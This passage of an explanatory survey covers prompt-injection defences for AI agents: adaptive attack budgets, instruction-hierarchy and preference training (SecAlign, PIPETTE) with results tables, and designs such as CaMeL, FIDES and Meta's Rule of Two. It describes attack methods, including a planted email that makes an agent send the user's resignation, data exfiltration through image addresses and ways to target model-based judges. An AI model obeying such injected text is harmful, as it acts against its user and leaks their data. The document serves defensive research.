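Kurakin and colleagues' main experiment shows how much the number of queries matters. They had 16 cooperating AI agents attack several models in 100 invented scenarios, with outside filters off and harmless tool calls as the attackers' goals. Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted attackers running on the same model in 87 scenarios when they had 150 queries, but in only 66 when they had the full 320. When the attackers ran on the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in all 100 scenarios at 150 queries. Reported alone, that last result would be misleading, because it reflects the weakness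 of the attackers.

Feedback also helps the attacker. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as both attacker and target, the target resisted in 61 scenarios when the attacker could read its reasoning, down from 73 when the attacker could not. A tester can give the attacker this access to look for flaws, but should report doing so.

Testers also have to explain how they chose their cases. Adaptive attacks are expensive, so *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) uses 40 cases for each model, all from a subset already known to be vulnerable. This is sensible for comparing defences on one model, but attack success rates will be higher than on the whole benchmark.

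*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a protocol for testing defences that check an agent's actions. The attacker knows the policy, and the protocol measures attack success, lost utility, added running time and the number of approvals users have to give. It treats approvals as a security risk because an attacker can try to persuade the person who gives them.

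The office assistant's owner would need a tester who knows the company's rules and its filter, and who can practise on a copy but sees no replies from the real assistant. The tester might be allowed 20 emails, since more would attract attention. The test should also include several hundred genuine supplier messages, some of them honest changes of address, to measure how many the filter blocks.

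## Can a model be trained to resist an attacker who knows its defences?

Warnings and filters leave the model itself unchanged, but a developer can also train the model to disregard injected text. This training gives an attacker no warning or filter threshold to read, and knowing that the model was trained on attacks helps him little. Practising on the trained model helps him far more, and he can do that by paying for access. A fair test of the training must therefore let the attacker try his texts on the finished model.

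### Ranking instructions by source

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank instructions by source. The developer's system prompt ranks highest, followed by the user's messages, the model's own earlier output and finally the output of tools. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked one. For example, a car dealer's chatbot should answer in Spanish if a customer asks, because the request fits the developer's instructions. If the customer orders it to sell him a car for $1, it should ignore the order, or refuse if it can't carry on otherwise.

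Wallace and colleagues made training examples in two ways. For instructions that fit together, they had a language model split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces. They then put the pieces at different priority levels and trained GPT-3.5 to answer as if the whole request had come from the highest level. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-priority one. They also trained a second model to write injections for web search results, rewarding it when the text misled GPT-3.5.

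Wallace and colleagues reported that their training improved a model's resistance to prompt extraction by 63 percent. Resistance to jailbreaks improved by more than 30 percent, although the training included no jailbreaks. The trained model also sometimes refused or ignored harmless requests.

For web pages and tool results, they simplified the problem by treating every instruction as one to ignore. The office assistant could not work that way, because the employee wants it to act on some emailed requests, such as a supplier's change of address, and disregard others that have the same rank. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels and penalises more serious violations more heavily, but this would not help the assistant, because a supplier's genuine notice and a thief's fake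 one would still have the same rank.

The ranking also relies on the software to label each piece of text correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that a trained model gives more influence to anything with a privileged label, so a labelling mistake becomes a security flaw. OpenClaw made such a mistake with its group-chat messages. Better training on the hierarchy would not have stopped the attacks that exploited this mistake, and might have made the models more likely to obey the mislabelled text.

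*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested gpt-oss-20b, a newer model that OpenAI had trained to rank instructions. Five kinds of static attack succeeded in 47 percent of AgentDojo cases on average, and an adaptive search succeeded in 37 of 40. The researchers had no version of the model without this training, so the results show that the trained model was still easy to hijack, but not how much the training helped.

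### Training a model to ignore instructions in data

StruQ takes a simpler approach than a ranking. The software divides the input into an instruction part and a data part, using reserved markers that it strips out of the data. The developers then train the model on examples with an injected instruction in the data part. Let x be such an input and y⁺ an answer that does what the user asked. Training adjusts the model's weights θ to minimise

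−log π_θ(y⁺ | x),

where π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to input x.

SecAlign and its successor, Meta SecAlign, also use a wrong answer, y⁻, which obeys the injection. Their training makes the right answer more likely relative to the wrong one. The usual objective for this is direct preference optimisation, which minimises

−log σ( β [ log (π_θ(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)) − log (π_θ(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)) ] ).

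π_ref is the model before this training, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), and β sets how strongly the loss responds to changes in the ratios. At the start, the two models are identical, so both ratios equal 1 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the model moves probability from the hijacked answer to the right one. It can also fall while the right answer becomes less likely, if the hijacked answer loses probability faster, so a low loss doesn't guarantee that the model still does its ordinary work well.

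In tests by He and colleagues on Llama 3.1 8B, Meta SecAlign cut the average success rate of static attacks on AgentDojo from 13.5 to 0.8 percent, but the share of ordinary tasks that the agent finished fell from 40 to 30 percent. Static attacks resemble the templated or hand-written injections in the training examples. Neither StruQ nor Meta SecAlign withstood the adaptive attacks of Nasr and colleagues.

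### Fixed collections and the strongest attack

Training on a fixed collection of N attacks minimises the average loss over that collection:

min over θ of (1/N) Σ L(θ, xᵢ).

L(θ, x) is large when text x makes a model with weights θ do what the attacker wants. Adversarial training, in its strict form, is a different problem:

min over θ of max over x in X of L(θ, x),

where X contains every text the attacker could use. DataSentinel's developers posed a problem of this kind for a detector, and here it applies to the agent's own model. The developer chooses the weights that do best against the strongest attack on those weights.

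A model's average loss on a fixed collection of attacks can never exceed its maximum loss over all possible texts, so it can have almost no loss on the collection and still fail badly on a text outside it. Training also adjusts the model only to attacks that already exist, while an attacker can choose his text after release by trying it on the finished model.

Nobody can search all possible texts, so developers train models against the strongest attacks they can find. How well a model resists attack depends on how well they search and whether they search again as the model changes, since training may fix one weakness and leave or create another.

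### Gemini 2.5

Shi and colleagues built training examples for Gemini 2.5 in three steps:

1. They generated varied conversations in which the model used tools and had access to invented private information.
2. They used TAP, beam search and the actor-critic attack to find injections that worked, then used these as seeds for another method that produced many thousands more.
3. They obtained a safe answer to each attack by adding a warning after the retrieved text, and a classifier removed any answers that still obeyed the injection.

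They fine-tuned the model on these answers and added reinforcement learning. The examples included attacks that used the email tool but none that used the calendar tool, so the calendar tests show how well the resistance carries over.

For testing, they reran the three attacks, this time searching for texts that worked on Gemini 2.5 itself with no outside defences. The attacker wanted the user's passport number. The table gives success rates in percent.

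| Attack | Email: Gemini 2.0 | Email: Gemini 2.5 | Calendar: Gemini 2.0 | Calendar: Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8 | 53.6 | 100 | 94.6 |
| Actor-critic | 66.2 | 40.8 | 96.8 | 59.6 |
| Beam search | 74.8 | 4.2 | 98.6 | 0 |

The average of the six rates fell from 89 to 42 percent. But an attacker would use whichever method worked best, and TAP's success with the calendar tool fell by only 5 points. TAP also needed only 2,160 queries to find its best text, compared with 4,320 on the older model.

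Retraining looked much more effective in a static test, which does not adapt the attacks to the new model. Shi and colleagues took 1,799 prompts with injections that they had optimised against Gemini 2.0. These succeeded 92 percent of the time on that model and 18 percent of the time on the retrained one. An attacker could still find new injections that worked by practising on the retrained model.

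Shi and colleagues report that adversarial training caused no noticeable loss of usefulness. They cite Gemini 2.5 Flash scoring as well as other top models on a public leaderboard, but this does not show how it would have scored without the training. The benefit of the training is also uncertain, because Gemini 2.5 differs from 2.0 in many other ways. They suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater general ability made it more vulnerable to attacks in ordinary language, which would hide part of the training's benefit.

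Adding the warning to Gemini 2.5 reduced TAP's success rate with the calendar tool from 94.6 to 6.2 percent. The rate against Gemini 2.0 with the same warning was 10.8 percent, so in this scenario the warning lowered the success rate more than the training did. The warning also included an instruction not to reveal private information, which would hinder a user who wanted to share some.

### OpenAI's automated attacker

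OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a process closer to the min-max problem. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack the agent in its Atlas browser. Before settling on an injection, the attacker could repeatedly test drafts in a simulator, which showed the full reasoning and actions the agent would produce in response, and revise them. OpenAI kept retraining the agent on the best attacks, prioritizing those that worked against its current version.

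In one example, the attacker planted an email that told the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and resigned on the user's behalf. Other attacks took tens or hundreds of steps.

This attacker had an advantage over outsiders because it could read reasoning that OpenAI does not show to users. Kurakin and colleagues found that such access helped attackers against a Gemini model. A developer may therefore find an attack before anyone else does, but an outsider needs only one attack that the developer missed.

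OpenAI released a retrained agent to all Atlas users but published no attack success rates from before or after the retraining, no results from a separate test attacker and no measure of lost usefulness. Its later system card for GPT-6 Astra does report falling attack success rates, one of them measured against the kind of attacker used in training. OpenAI also advised Atlas users to avoid broad requests, such as telling the agent to review their email and do whatever was needed. Ma and colleagues' tests of filters support that advice.

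### Repetition and variety in training attacks

Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reported in November that agents trained on a larger collection of attacks were easier to hijack, a result that comes from PIPETTE. He and colleagues ran two existing attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 practice cases. Each tool trains a model to write injections. They kept every injection that worked and trained agents on each collection.

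The researchers trained the agents in two ways. In the first, the agent learned to copy what the untrained model had done when there was no injection. In the second, it made its own attempts and earned a reward for finishing the user's task without doing the attacker's. They then tried three unfamiliar attacks on 40 AgentDojo cases. The percentages below are the success rates of whichever attack did best, and the last column is for a third tool they built.

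| Model | Measure | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Working attacks collected | 4,282 | 7,132 | 8,299 |
| Qwen3-4B | Success after training by copying | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | Success after training by reward | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Working attacks collected | 1,671 | 1,783 | 2,112 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Success after training by copying | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |
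| Llama 3.1 8B | Success after training by reward | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |

PISmith found more attacks than RL-Hammer, but training on them produced the weaker agent in three of the four comparisons. Zorz notes that the 40 cases were ones in which simple attacks had already beaten the untrained Qwen3-4B, so training had probably improved even an agent that failed 19 of them.

The evidence that PISmith's larger collection did harm is thin. The biggest gap, 47.5 against 27.5 percent, is 19 cases against 11. Its standard error is

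√(0.475 × 0.525 / 40 + 0.275 × 0.725 / 40) ≈ 0.106,

which gives a 95 percent interval from about zero to 41 points. The other three gaps are only one or two cases each. PIPETTE's collections were the largest of all and produced the strongest agents, so size was not the problem in itself.

He and colleagues think the problem was repetition. Once an attack tool finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it can earn its reward by using the same trick everywhere. RL-Hammer and PISmith both include measures to encourage variety, but these assess the wording. RL-Hammer's developers had found that the tool could satisfy such measures by changing capitalisation or adding irrelevant text.

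An attacker's best success rate depends on the best trick still open to him. If training closes one trick and leaves another that works 40 percent of the time, his best rate is still at least 40 percent, whether the collection held ten versions of the first trick or 7,000. PIPETTE therefore rewards new tricks rather than new wording:

1. A language model describes, in general terms, how each successful attack redirects the agent.
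2. Software turns each description into a vector x and learns a dictionary of basic strategies, d₁ to d_K. It represents each description as x ≈ γ₁d₁ + … + γ_K d_K, with most of the weights γ equal to zero.
3. When the tool produces a new attack, the software picks out the strategies that best match it. A language model rates how fully they explain the attack, which gives a score E between 0 and 1.
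4. A successful attack earns an extra reward of 1 − E, and a failed one earns nothing extra.

A reworded attack matches strategies already in the dictionary, so E is close to 1 and the extra reward is almost zero. The software regularly adds new strategies to the dictionary, so the tool can't keep earning the extra reward for the same strategy.

He and colleagues used the same score to check how well each collection explained unfamiliar attacks. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.2, while PIPETTE's reached about 0.6. That fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because nobody has compared the scores with human judgements, and the collections differed in size and in how the tools sampled the cases. Training one model on repetitive attacks and another on the same number of varied attacks would be a better test.

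### How well PIPETTE's agents resisted

Training by copying gave low success rates but cost the most usefulness. With RL-Hammer's attacks, it cut the share of ordinary tasks that Llama 3.1 8B finished from 40 to 15 percent. He and colleagues therefore developed their own version of training by reward. It teaches the agent to make two checks before acting, which are whether the latest tool result tries to redirect it and whether each planned tool call serves the user's request. The main reward for an attacked run is

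u × (1 − a),

where u is 1 if the agent finished the user's task and a is 1 if it carried out the attacker's. An agent that stops work whenever it sees something suspicious earns nothing.

This reward does not show which part of a run went wrong, so a second one applies to each token. The software compares the token's probability after a note telling the agent to ignore the injection with its probability after a note telling it to obey:

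log [ P(token | note to ignore) / P(token | note to obey) ].

Training encourages tokens for which this is high. The notes are available only in training, when the developer knows where the injection is.

The test attackers were TAP and a genetic search, which keeps a varied pool of texts and rewrites the promising ones. Each had about 250 attempts per case. The first two columns of results give the percentage of 40 cases in which the attack succeeded, and the last gives the percentage of 97 ordinary tasks that the agent finished. SecOPD trains a model to imitate a teacher model given the same material without the injection.

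| Model | Training against injection | TAP | Genetic search | Ordinary tasks finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 7.5 | 17.5 | 40.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta SecAlign | 2.5 | 12.5 | 29.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PIPETTE | 0.0 | 2.5 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 40.0 | 70.0 | 93.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 15.0 | 30.0 | 84.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 2.5 | 5.0 | 92.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Instruction hierarchy | 50.0 | 92.5 | 50.5 |
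| gpt-oss-20b | Hierarchy and PIPETTE | 5.0 | 10.0 | 49.5 |

These comparisons isolate the effect of the training better than Gemini's, because each pairs the same model with and without it. With PIPETTE, each model finished only one more or one fewer ordinary task. But under attack, Qwen3.6-27B finished the user's task in 35 or 36 of the 40 cases, down from 39.

He and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the agent's design and its defence, but the attackers they tested were weaker. Neither search was given any information about PIPETTE, and both learned only from watching the agent's runs. An attacker who knew about the two checks could target them, perhaps by presenting his goal as a step in the user's request. The results therefore apply to an attacker who can practise on the agent but doesn't know how its developers trained it.

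The model that wrote the attacks was also small, with 4 billion parameters. It beat the untrained Llama 3.1 8B in only 7 of 40 cases, which left little room to show an improvement. Kurakin and colleagues' tests showed that a weak attacking model can make its target look safer than it is. With only 40 cases, the 10 percent observed on gpt-oss-20b is compatible with a true rate between about 4 and 23 percent.

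PIPETTE also searches for attacks only once, against the untrained model. It does not look for weaknesses that appear during training, so it solves the min-max problem less fully than a repeated search like OpenAI's could. He and colleagues leave further rounds to later work.

### Whether training can remove the weakness

Developers have reported falling attack success rates, including in recent system cards from Anthropic and OpenAI. But David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be. He accepts that various techniques make attacks harder. He still advises companies to be wary of any product that claims to stop them, and to consider not using a language model where they can't tolerate the remaining risk.

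OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01* similarly traces the problem to the single stream of tokens that models read, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* quotes OWASP contributor Ariel Fogel calling it an unsolved architectural problem. Both statements describe present models and do not go as far as David C's prediction.

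The two sides disagree less than they seem to. OpenAI itself wrote that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved, and Shi and colleagues say that training alone is not a sufficient defence. An attacker with 20 attempts can also succeed less often against each new model while one with 20,000 still gets through. In that case both sides would be right, and the practical disagreement is over how much a company should let a trained model do unsupervised.

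The answer depends partly on scale. Suppose each attack email independently has a 0.2 percent chance of success. A company that receives 20 a year has about a 4 percent chance of at least one success, a risk it might accept. A provider whose million customers each receive one should expect about 2,000 successes.

A model can't guarantee resistance because it reads instructions and data as a single stream of tokens, but that doesn't determine how often attacks must succeed. Tests can't establish a rate of zero either. If n independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Showing that it is below 1 in 100,000 would therefore take about 300,000 attempts without a success, and the result would hold only for attacks like those tested. Overturning David C's prediction would require a model whose design prevents data from acting as instructions, as a parameterised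 query does.

Better tests could settle whether training makes attacks impractical. Testers would search for new attacks on each successive model, raise the attack budget until the success rate stopped rising, and report how much of the budget each success took. They would include tricks the developer had not trained the model on, and give some attackers the training method and the weights. For a private model, only the developer or an evaluator it admits could run tests with that access. If the best attack needed a much larger budget with every model, the developers would have a strong case that training makes attacks impractical. If attackers kept recovering their old success rates with similar effort, as TAP nearly did against Gemini 2.5's calendar tool, falling success rates for old attacks would be weak evidence of resistance.

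Counts of real incidents are less useful, because a low count could mean that models resist well, that few criminals have tried, or that victims have not noticed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP's August list again ranked prompt injection first, although there were relatively few incidents on record.

The tests would also need to include false facts, which this kind of training barely addresses. PIPETTE's checks let a tool result supply data for the user's request but not a new goal. When an employee asks the office assistant to deal with the morning's mail, the thief's email supplies a new address and a valid invoice number. An agent that made both checks correctly could still update the record, as it should for an honest supplier.

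## Can an agent be designed so that knowing its rules does not help?

Even a well-trained model may sometimes obey an attacker's text, but the software around the model can make certain actions impossible, however the attacker words the text and however much he knows about the agent. The aim is that, for a given user request, changing the untrusted content should not change which sensitive actions are possible.

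### A condition on possible actions

Write q for the user's request, u for the untrusted content, and c for everything the company controls, such as the system prompt, the tool permissions and its own records. Let P(q, c, u) be the set of sensitive actions that the software would let through, however the model behaved. A sensitive action here means a tool call together with the arguments that make it dangerous, such as the address that receives a file. The condition is

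P(q, c, u) = P(q, c, u′) for all u and u′.

Changing the emails never changes the set of sensitive actions. Security researchers call this kind of condition non-interference.

The condition covers every possible text, so if the attacker's goal is outside P, his best success rate is zero whatever he knows. If the goal is inside P, the condition gives no protection. For example, if an employee asks the office assistant to sort the morning's mail into five folders, a stranger's email can influence which folder it goes into, because all five moves are in P.

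The office assistant violates the condition because an email can make a change of address possible by quoting an open invoice number. An agent that took no actions would satisfy it. In practice, developers enforce the condition only for a few arguments, such as recipients and account numbers, and let untrusted text affect the rest.

### Separating the planner from the reader

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing an agent's work between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but it never sees untrusted content. A quarantined model reads untrusted content but has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, runs both models and stores untrusted text in named variables. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the work goes as follows:

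1. The controller passes the request to the privileged model, which asks for the latest email.
2. The controller fetches the email and stores it as VAR1. It tells the privileged model only that name.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1. The controller gives the text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as VAR2.
4. The privileged model asks to display VAR2, and the controller shows the summary to the user.

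Instructions hidden in the email reach only the quarantined model, which can't act on them. The controller may show the quarantined model's answer to the privileged model only if it can verify that the answer is harmless, for instance by checking that it is one of a few fixed categories. Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model would undo the protection.

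*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes a flaw that researchers at Google DeepMind later found in the pattern. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he wanted, and both Bob's address and the document's name are in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to read the notes to find the address. Text in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead, and the controller then sends the document there. The privileged model's plan is correct and stays the same throughout, because the attacker changes only a value that the plan uses.

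### Tracking where each value came from

The Google DeepMind team, Debenedetti and colleagues, built a system called CaMeL in 2025 to close this gap. It keeps the two models and adds a record of where every value came from:

1. The planning model sees only the user's request and turns it into a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program. When a line requires someone to read untrusted text, the interpreter calls the quarantined model, which has to answer in a set format, such as an email address.
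3. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with the people who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels of the arguments against a policy. For sending email, the policy might require a recipient from a trusted source. If the recipient came from somewhere else, the software refuses or asks the user.

In Bob's case, the notes are untrusted, so the address taken from them is too, and the agent doesn't send the document without the user's approval.

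This works because a computed value inherits the restrictions of all its inputs. If a step computes z from x₁ to xₙ, then

label(z) = label(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(xₙ),

where ⊔ gives the least restrictive label that is still at least as restrictive as each of the inputs. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that labels most often record integrity, meaning whether data is trusted, and confidentiality, meaning whether it is secret. A more detailed version keeps a list of possible writers and a list of permitted readers for each value:

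writers(z) = writers(x₁) ∪ … ∪ writers(xₙ)

readers(z) = readers(x₁) ∩ … ∩ readers(xₙ).

Suppose the office assistant writes a memo using a supplier's price list, which the supplier and staff may read, and an internal budget, which only staff may read. Only staff may read the memo, and the supplier counts as one of its possible writers. The rule is cautious because nobody can tell for certain which inputs influenced a language model's output. So a summary of a hundred internal documents and one stranger's email is untrusted as a whole.

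According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, CaMeL completed 77 percent of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent, and none of the attacks it is meant to stop succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens, so it costs well over twice as much to run. The company must also write and maintain a policy for its tools.

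### FIDES

In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe FIDES, a system they built at Microsoft. They assume the attacker knows which model the agent uses, its system prompt and its tool descriptions, so the protection does not depend on keeping these secret.

CaMeL writes its program in advance, whereas the planning model in FIDES chooses one tool call at a time, like an ordinary agent. The software keeps a single label for everything the planning model has read. When a tool returns data, the software shows the planning model the fields that would leave this label unchanged and hides the rest in variables. For example, it might show an email's date but hide its subject and body. Before a tool call, the software applies two kinds of policy. The first requires a trusted context and trusted arguments for any consequential action. The second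 allows information to go only to people allowed to read all of it. A company can relax the first policy for particular arguments, so that untrusted text can form a message's body but never supply its recipient.

Some tasks require the planning model to learn something about a hidden text. If the user asks the agent to add any meeting requests to the calendar, the planning model has to know whether the text contains one. FIDES lets it ask a quarantined model a question that can only be answered yes or no. A choice among k options carries at most log₂ k bits, so a yes or no carries at most one bit, which is too little to hold an instruction. The attacker can still determine the answer, but this only lets them choose between two branches the planning model has prepared.

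Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and a fixed injection that specified the tool calls the attacker wanted. The table shows the number of successful attacks on each agent and the percentage of ordinary tasks it finished when not under attack. The variables-only agent hides every tool result and has no quarantined model to query.

| Agent | Policy enforced | Successful attacks | Office tasks | Travel | Banking | Chat |
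|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary, with labels | Yes | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| Variables only | Yes | 0 | 48.0 | 44.0 | 56.3 | 35.2 |
| FIDES | No | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES | Yes | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The policy stopped the attacks with all three designs, and FIDES let the agent finish more tasks under it. Averaged over the four settings, the ordinary agent finished 84 percent of tasks without the policy and 42 percent with it. FIDES finished 50 percent with the policy, recovering about 8 of the 42 points lost. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, its advantage over the ordinary agent grew to 16 points. Current models are much better at using tools and would probably lose fewer points under the policy, but these results don't show how many fewer.

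The zeros mean that no attack broke the policy, not that no attack did harm. AgentDojo's own checks counted three successes against FIDES with the policy on. Costa and colleagues reviewed every reported success by hand and excluded some because the policy allowed the action, such as sending a chat message without a link, and others because the attack had changed only some text. The researchers also had unusually good information for labelling the data. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, but a company labelling its own data has no such list of attacks.

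### Where the address change stops

Suppose the company rebuilds the office assistant with a design like CaMeL's. Under the new policy, the software may save an address to a supplier's record only if everyone who could have written that address is an employee. The thief sends the same email as before, quoting a real open invoice.

1. An employee asks the assistant to deal with the morning's mail. The planning model has not seen the mail. It writes a program that sorts each message into one of four categories and sets out what to do for each.
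2. The quarantined model reads the thief's email and returns "change of address". The software confirms that this is one of the four categories.
3. The quarantined model extracts the supplier's name, the invoice number and the new address. The software labels all three as written by the sender of the email.
4. The program calls the tool that edits supplier records. The software finds an outsider among the possible writers of the address and blocks the call, even though the invoice is open. It adds the notice to a list for an employee, who phones the supplier on the number already on file.
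5. A few days later, another employee asks the assistant to send the contract. The record still holds the supplier's real address, and the contract goes there.

The outcome would be the same even if the quarantined model followed all of the thief's instructions. It could return a different address or the wrong category, but the software assigns the label based on where the message came from, without using a model.

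The label has to stay with the address after the software stores it. If a badly built version dropped the labels when the assistant saved new addresses as drafts, a later task would read the thief's address from the company's own database and treat it as trusted. FIDES guards against this by updating the labels of stored data whenever a tool writes to it.

Suppose the company publishes the new policy and the software's code. A thief who read the old policy learned that he had to supply an open invoice number, and he could find one. From the new policy he learns that an employee must have supplied the address, and no wording in an email changes who wrote it. Knowing the rules therefore doesn't help him at all by this route. He does learn from the published policy that an employee will phone the supplier, so he may try to deceive one of them instead, but that attack would also work on a company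 without an agent.

### Agents for narrower jobs

Tracking every value takes a lot of engineering. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, argue that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees while they depend on current language models, and that developers should build agents that can't perform arbitrary tasks. They describe six design patterns, guided by the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any consequential action.

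| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads their results | Nothing, unless the text is in the user's own request |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes the list of tool calls before it reads anything | The arguments of those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer | The answer about that document |
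| Dual model | A model with tools handles untrusted text only through variables | The values in the variables |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | The data that the program processes |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | The query that the model derives from the request |

The map-reduce pattern suits jobs such as finding this month's invoices among many files and emailing them to the accounts department. A separate model checks each file and reports only whether it is an invoice. The most an attacker can do is get a hostile file counted as an invoice, which they could also do by submitting a forged one. Knowing the design therefore doesn't help the attacker in this case.

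Plan-then-execute gives less protection. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss. The plan fixes the tools and the recipient, so text injected into a calendar entry can't redirect the email, but it can rewrite the whole message.

### Simpler limits

A company can restrict an ordinary agent without separating models or labelling data. The oldest such rule is least privilege, which gives a program only the access its job requires. An assistant that sorts mail doesn't need a tool for editing supplier records, and an attacker can't make it call a tool it lacks. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential doesn't determine which actions an agent may take.

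Software can also withdraw tools partway through a task. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) describes an agent that looks up its user's account number, reads an email and shows her a summary. If the agent can fetch web pages, an injection can make it send the account number to the attacker's site as part of a web address. The software can prevent this by revoking the fetching tool when the agent opens the email. A computer-checked proof in the paper shows that if, when the agent first reads untrusted content, the software permanently revokes every tool an injection could call, the messages an attacker receives reveal nothing that the task itself would not.

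If the software revokes the tool after the agent has read the email but before it looks up the account number, an injection can still send out private data that the agent remembers from an earlier session. The proof also assumes that the software fixes the plan before any untrusted read, that each injection triggers a single call, and that the secrets don't affect when the model obeys it. Revoking tools this early stops the agent from answering the email. A monitor that blocked every call would pass Dongol's test, so a company has to measure separately whether the agent can still do its job.

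Willison, posting as simonw, uses the name "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, find the data and send it out. Removing any one of them prevents the theft. Communication is hard to remove because loading an image from the attacker's site can send data in the image's address, and so can a link that the user clicks. The trifecta also concerns only theft, and an agent that can't communicate externally may still delete files.

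Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more kinds of harm. It allows an agent at most two of three properties within a session:

- [A] It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three requires supervision, such as a person's approval. In Meta's example of the rule, an attacker wants an email assistant to forward the contents of an inbox. The developer can let the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, give it no private data, or require a person to check any draft addressed to an untrusted recipient.

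How the rule applies to the office assistant depends on whether the company classifies the supplier record as a sensitive system. The assistant originally sent files only to addresses in that record, but it could also edit the record, so the restriction didn't guarantee trusted recipients. Suppose the company splits the two jobs between separate sessions. The first reads mail and edits addresses, while the second sends contracts and reads no mail. The second session has only properties B and C. If the company doesn't classify the record as sensitive, the first has only A and C. Both sessions would then comply with the rule, but the thief would still get the contract because his address passes from one session to the other through the record. If the company does classify the record as sensitive, the first session has all three properties and needs supervision. Designers therefore need to trace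 where each stored value came from as well as count properties.

### Approval by a person

CaMeL and the Rule of Two both ask a person to decide when the software can't. In 2023, Willison predicted that this would fail because people use an assistant to avoid tedious work and would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible. He gave no measurements, but products have since moved in the direction he expected. Willison notes in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that in 2026 Anthropic made auto mode, which spares users from approving every action, the default in its coding agent Claude Code on three subscription plans.

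Approval also has to apply to a specific message. In another of Dongol's examples, the agent reads an email, the user reads and approves a reply, and the agent sends it. If the approval permits the next message whatever it contains, an injection can use it to send private data before the agent sends the reply. The software can prevent this by tying the approval to the exact recipient and text.

Even an exact approval helps only if the person can tell a good action from a bad one. An employee who sees only a supplier's new address and the email it came from has no more information than a filter would, so she still has to phone the supplier. Asking for approval only when the person can tell the difference would also reduce the number of requests, which should make people more likely to read them.

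### Attacks on designs that restrict actions

Most published results for these designs come from fixed attacks, so they may be too favourable, as the results for filters were. Ma and colleagues also used AutoDojo, whose attacker doesn't know which defence is in place, to test four defences that restrict what an agent can do: CaMeL; Progent, which checks each tool call against rules; DRIFT, which holds the agent to a plan; and ROPE, which accepts a sensitive argument only if its value traces back to the user.

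Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective of the ten defences they tested, but it also reduced completion of ordinary tasks the most on four of the five models. On GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded in about half of cases without a defence, 7.7 percent with Progent and 6.4 percent with DRIFT. The fixed attack succeeded against DRIFT in 2.6 percent of cases. Ma and colleagues attribute some of DRIFT's weakness to its use of a language model to judge whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task, since attackers can target a model's judgement just as they can target a filter's.

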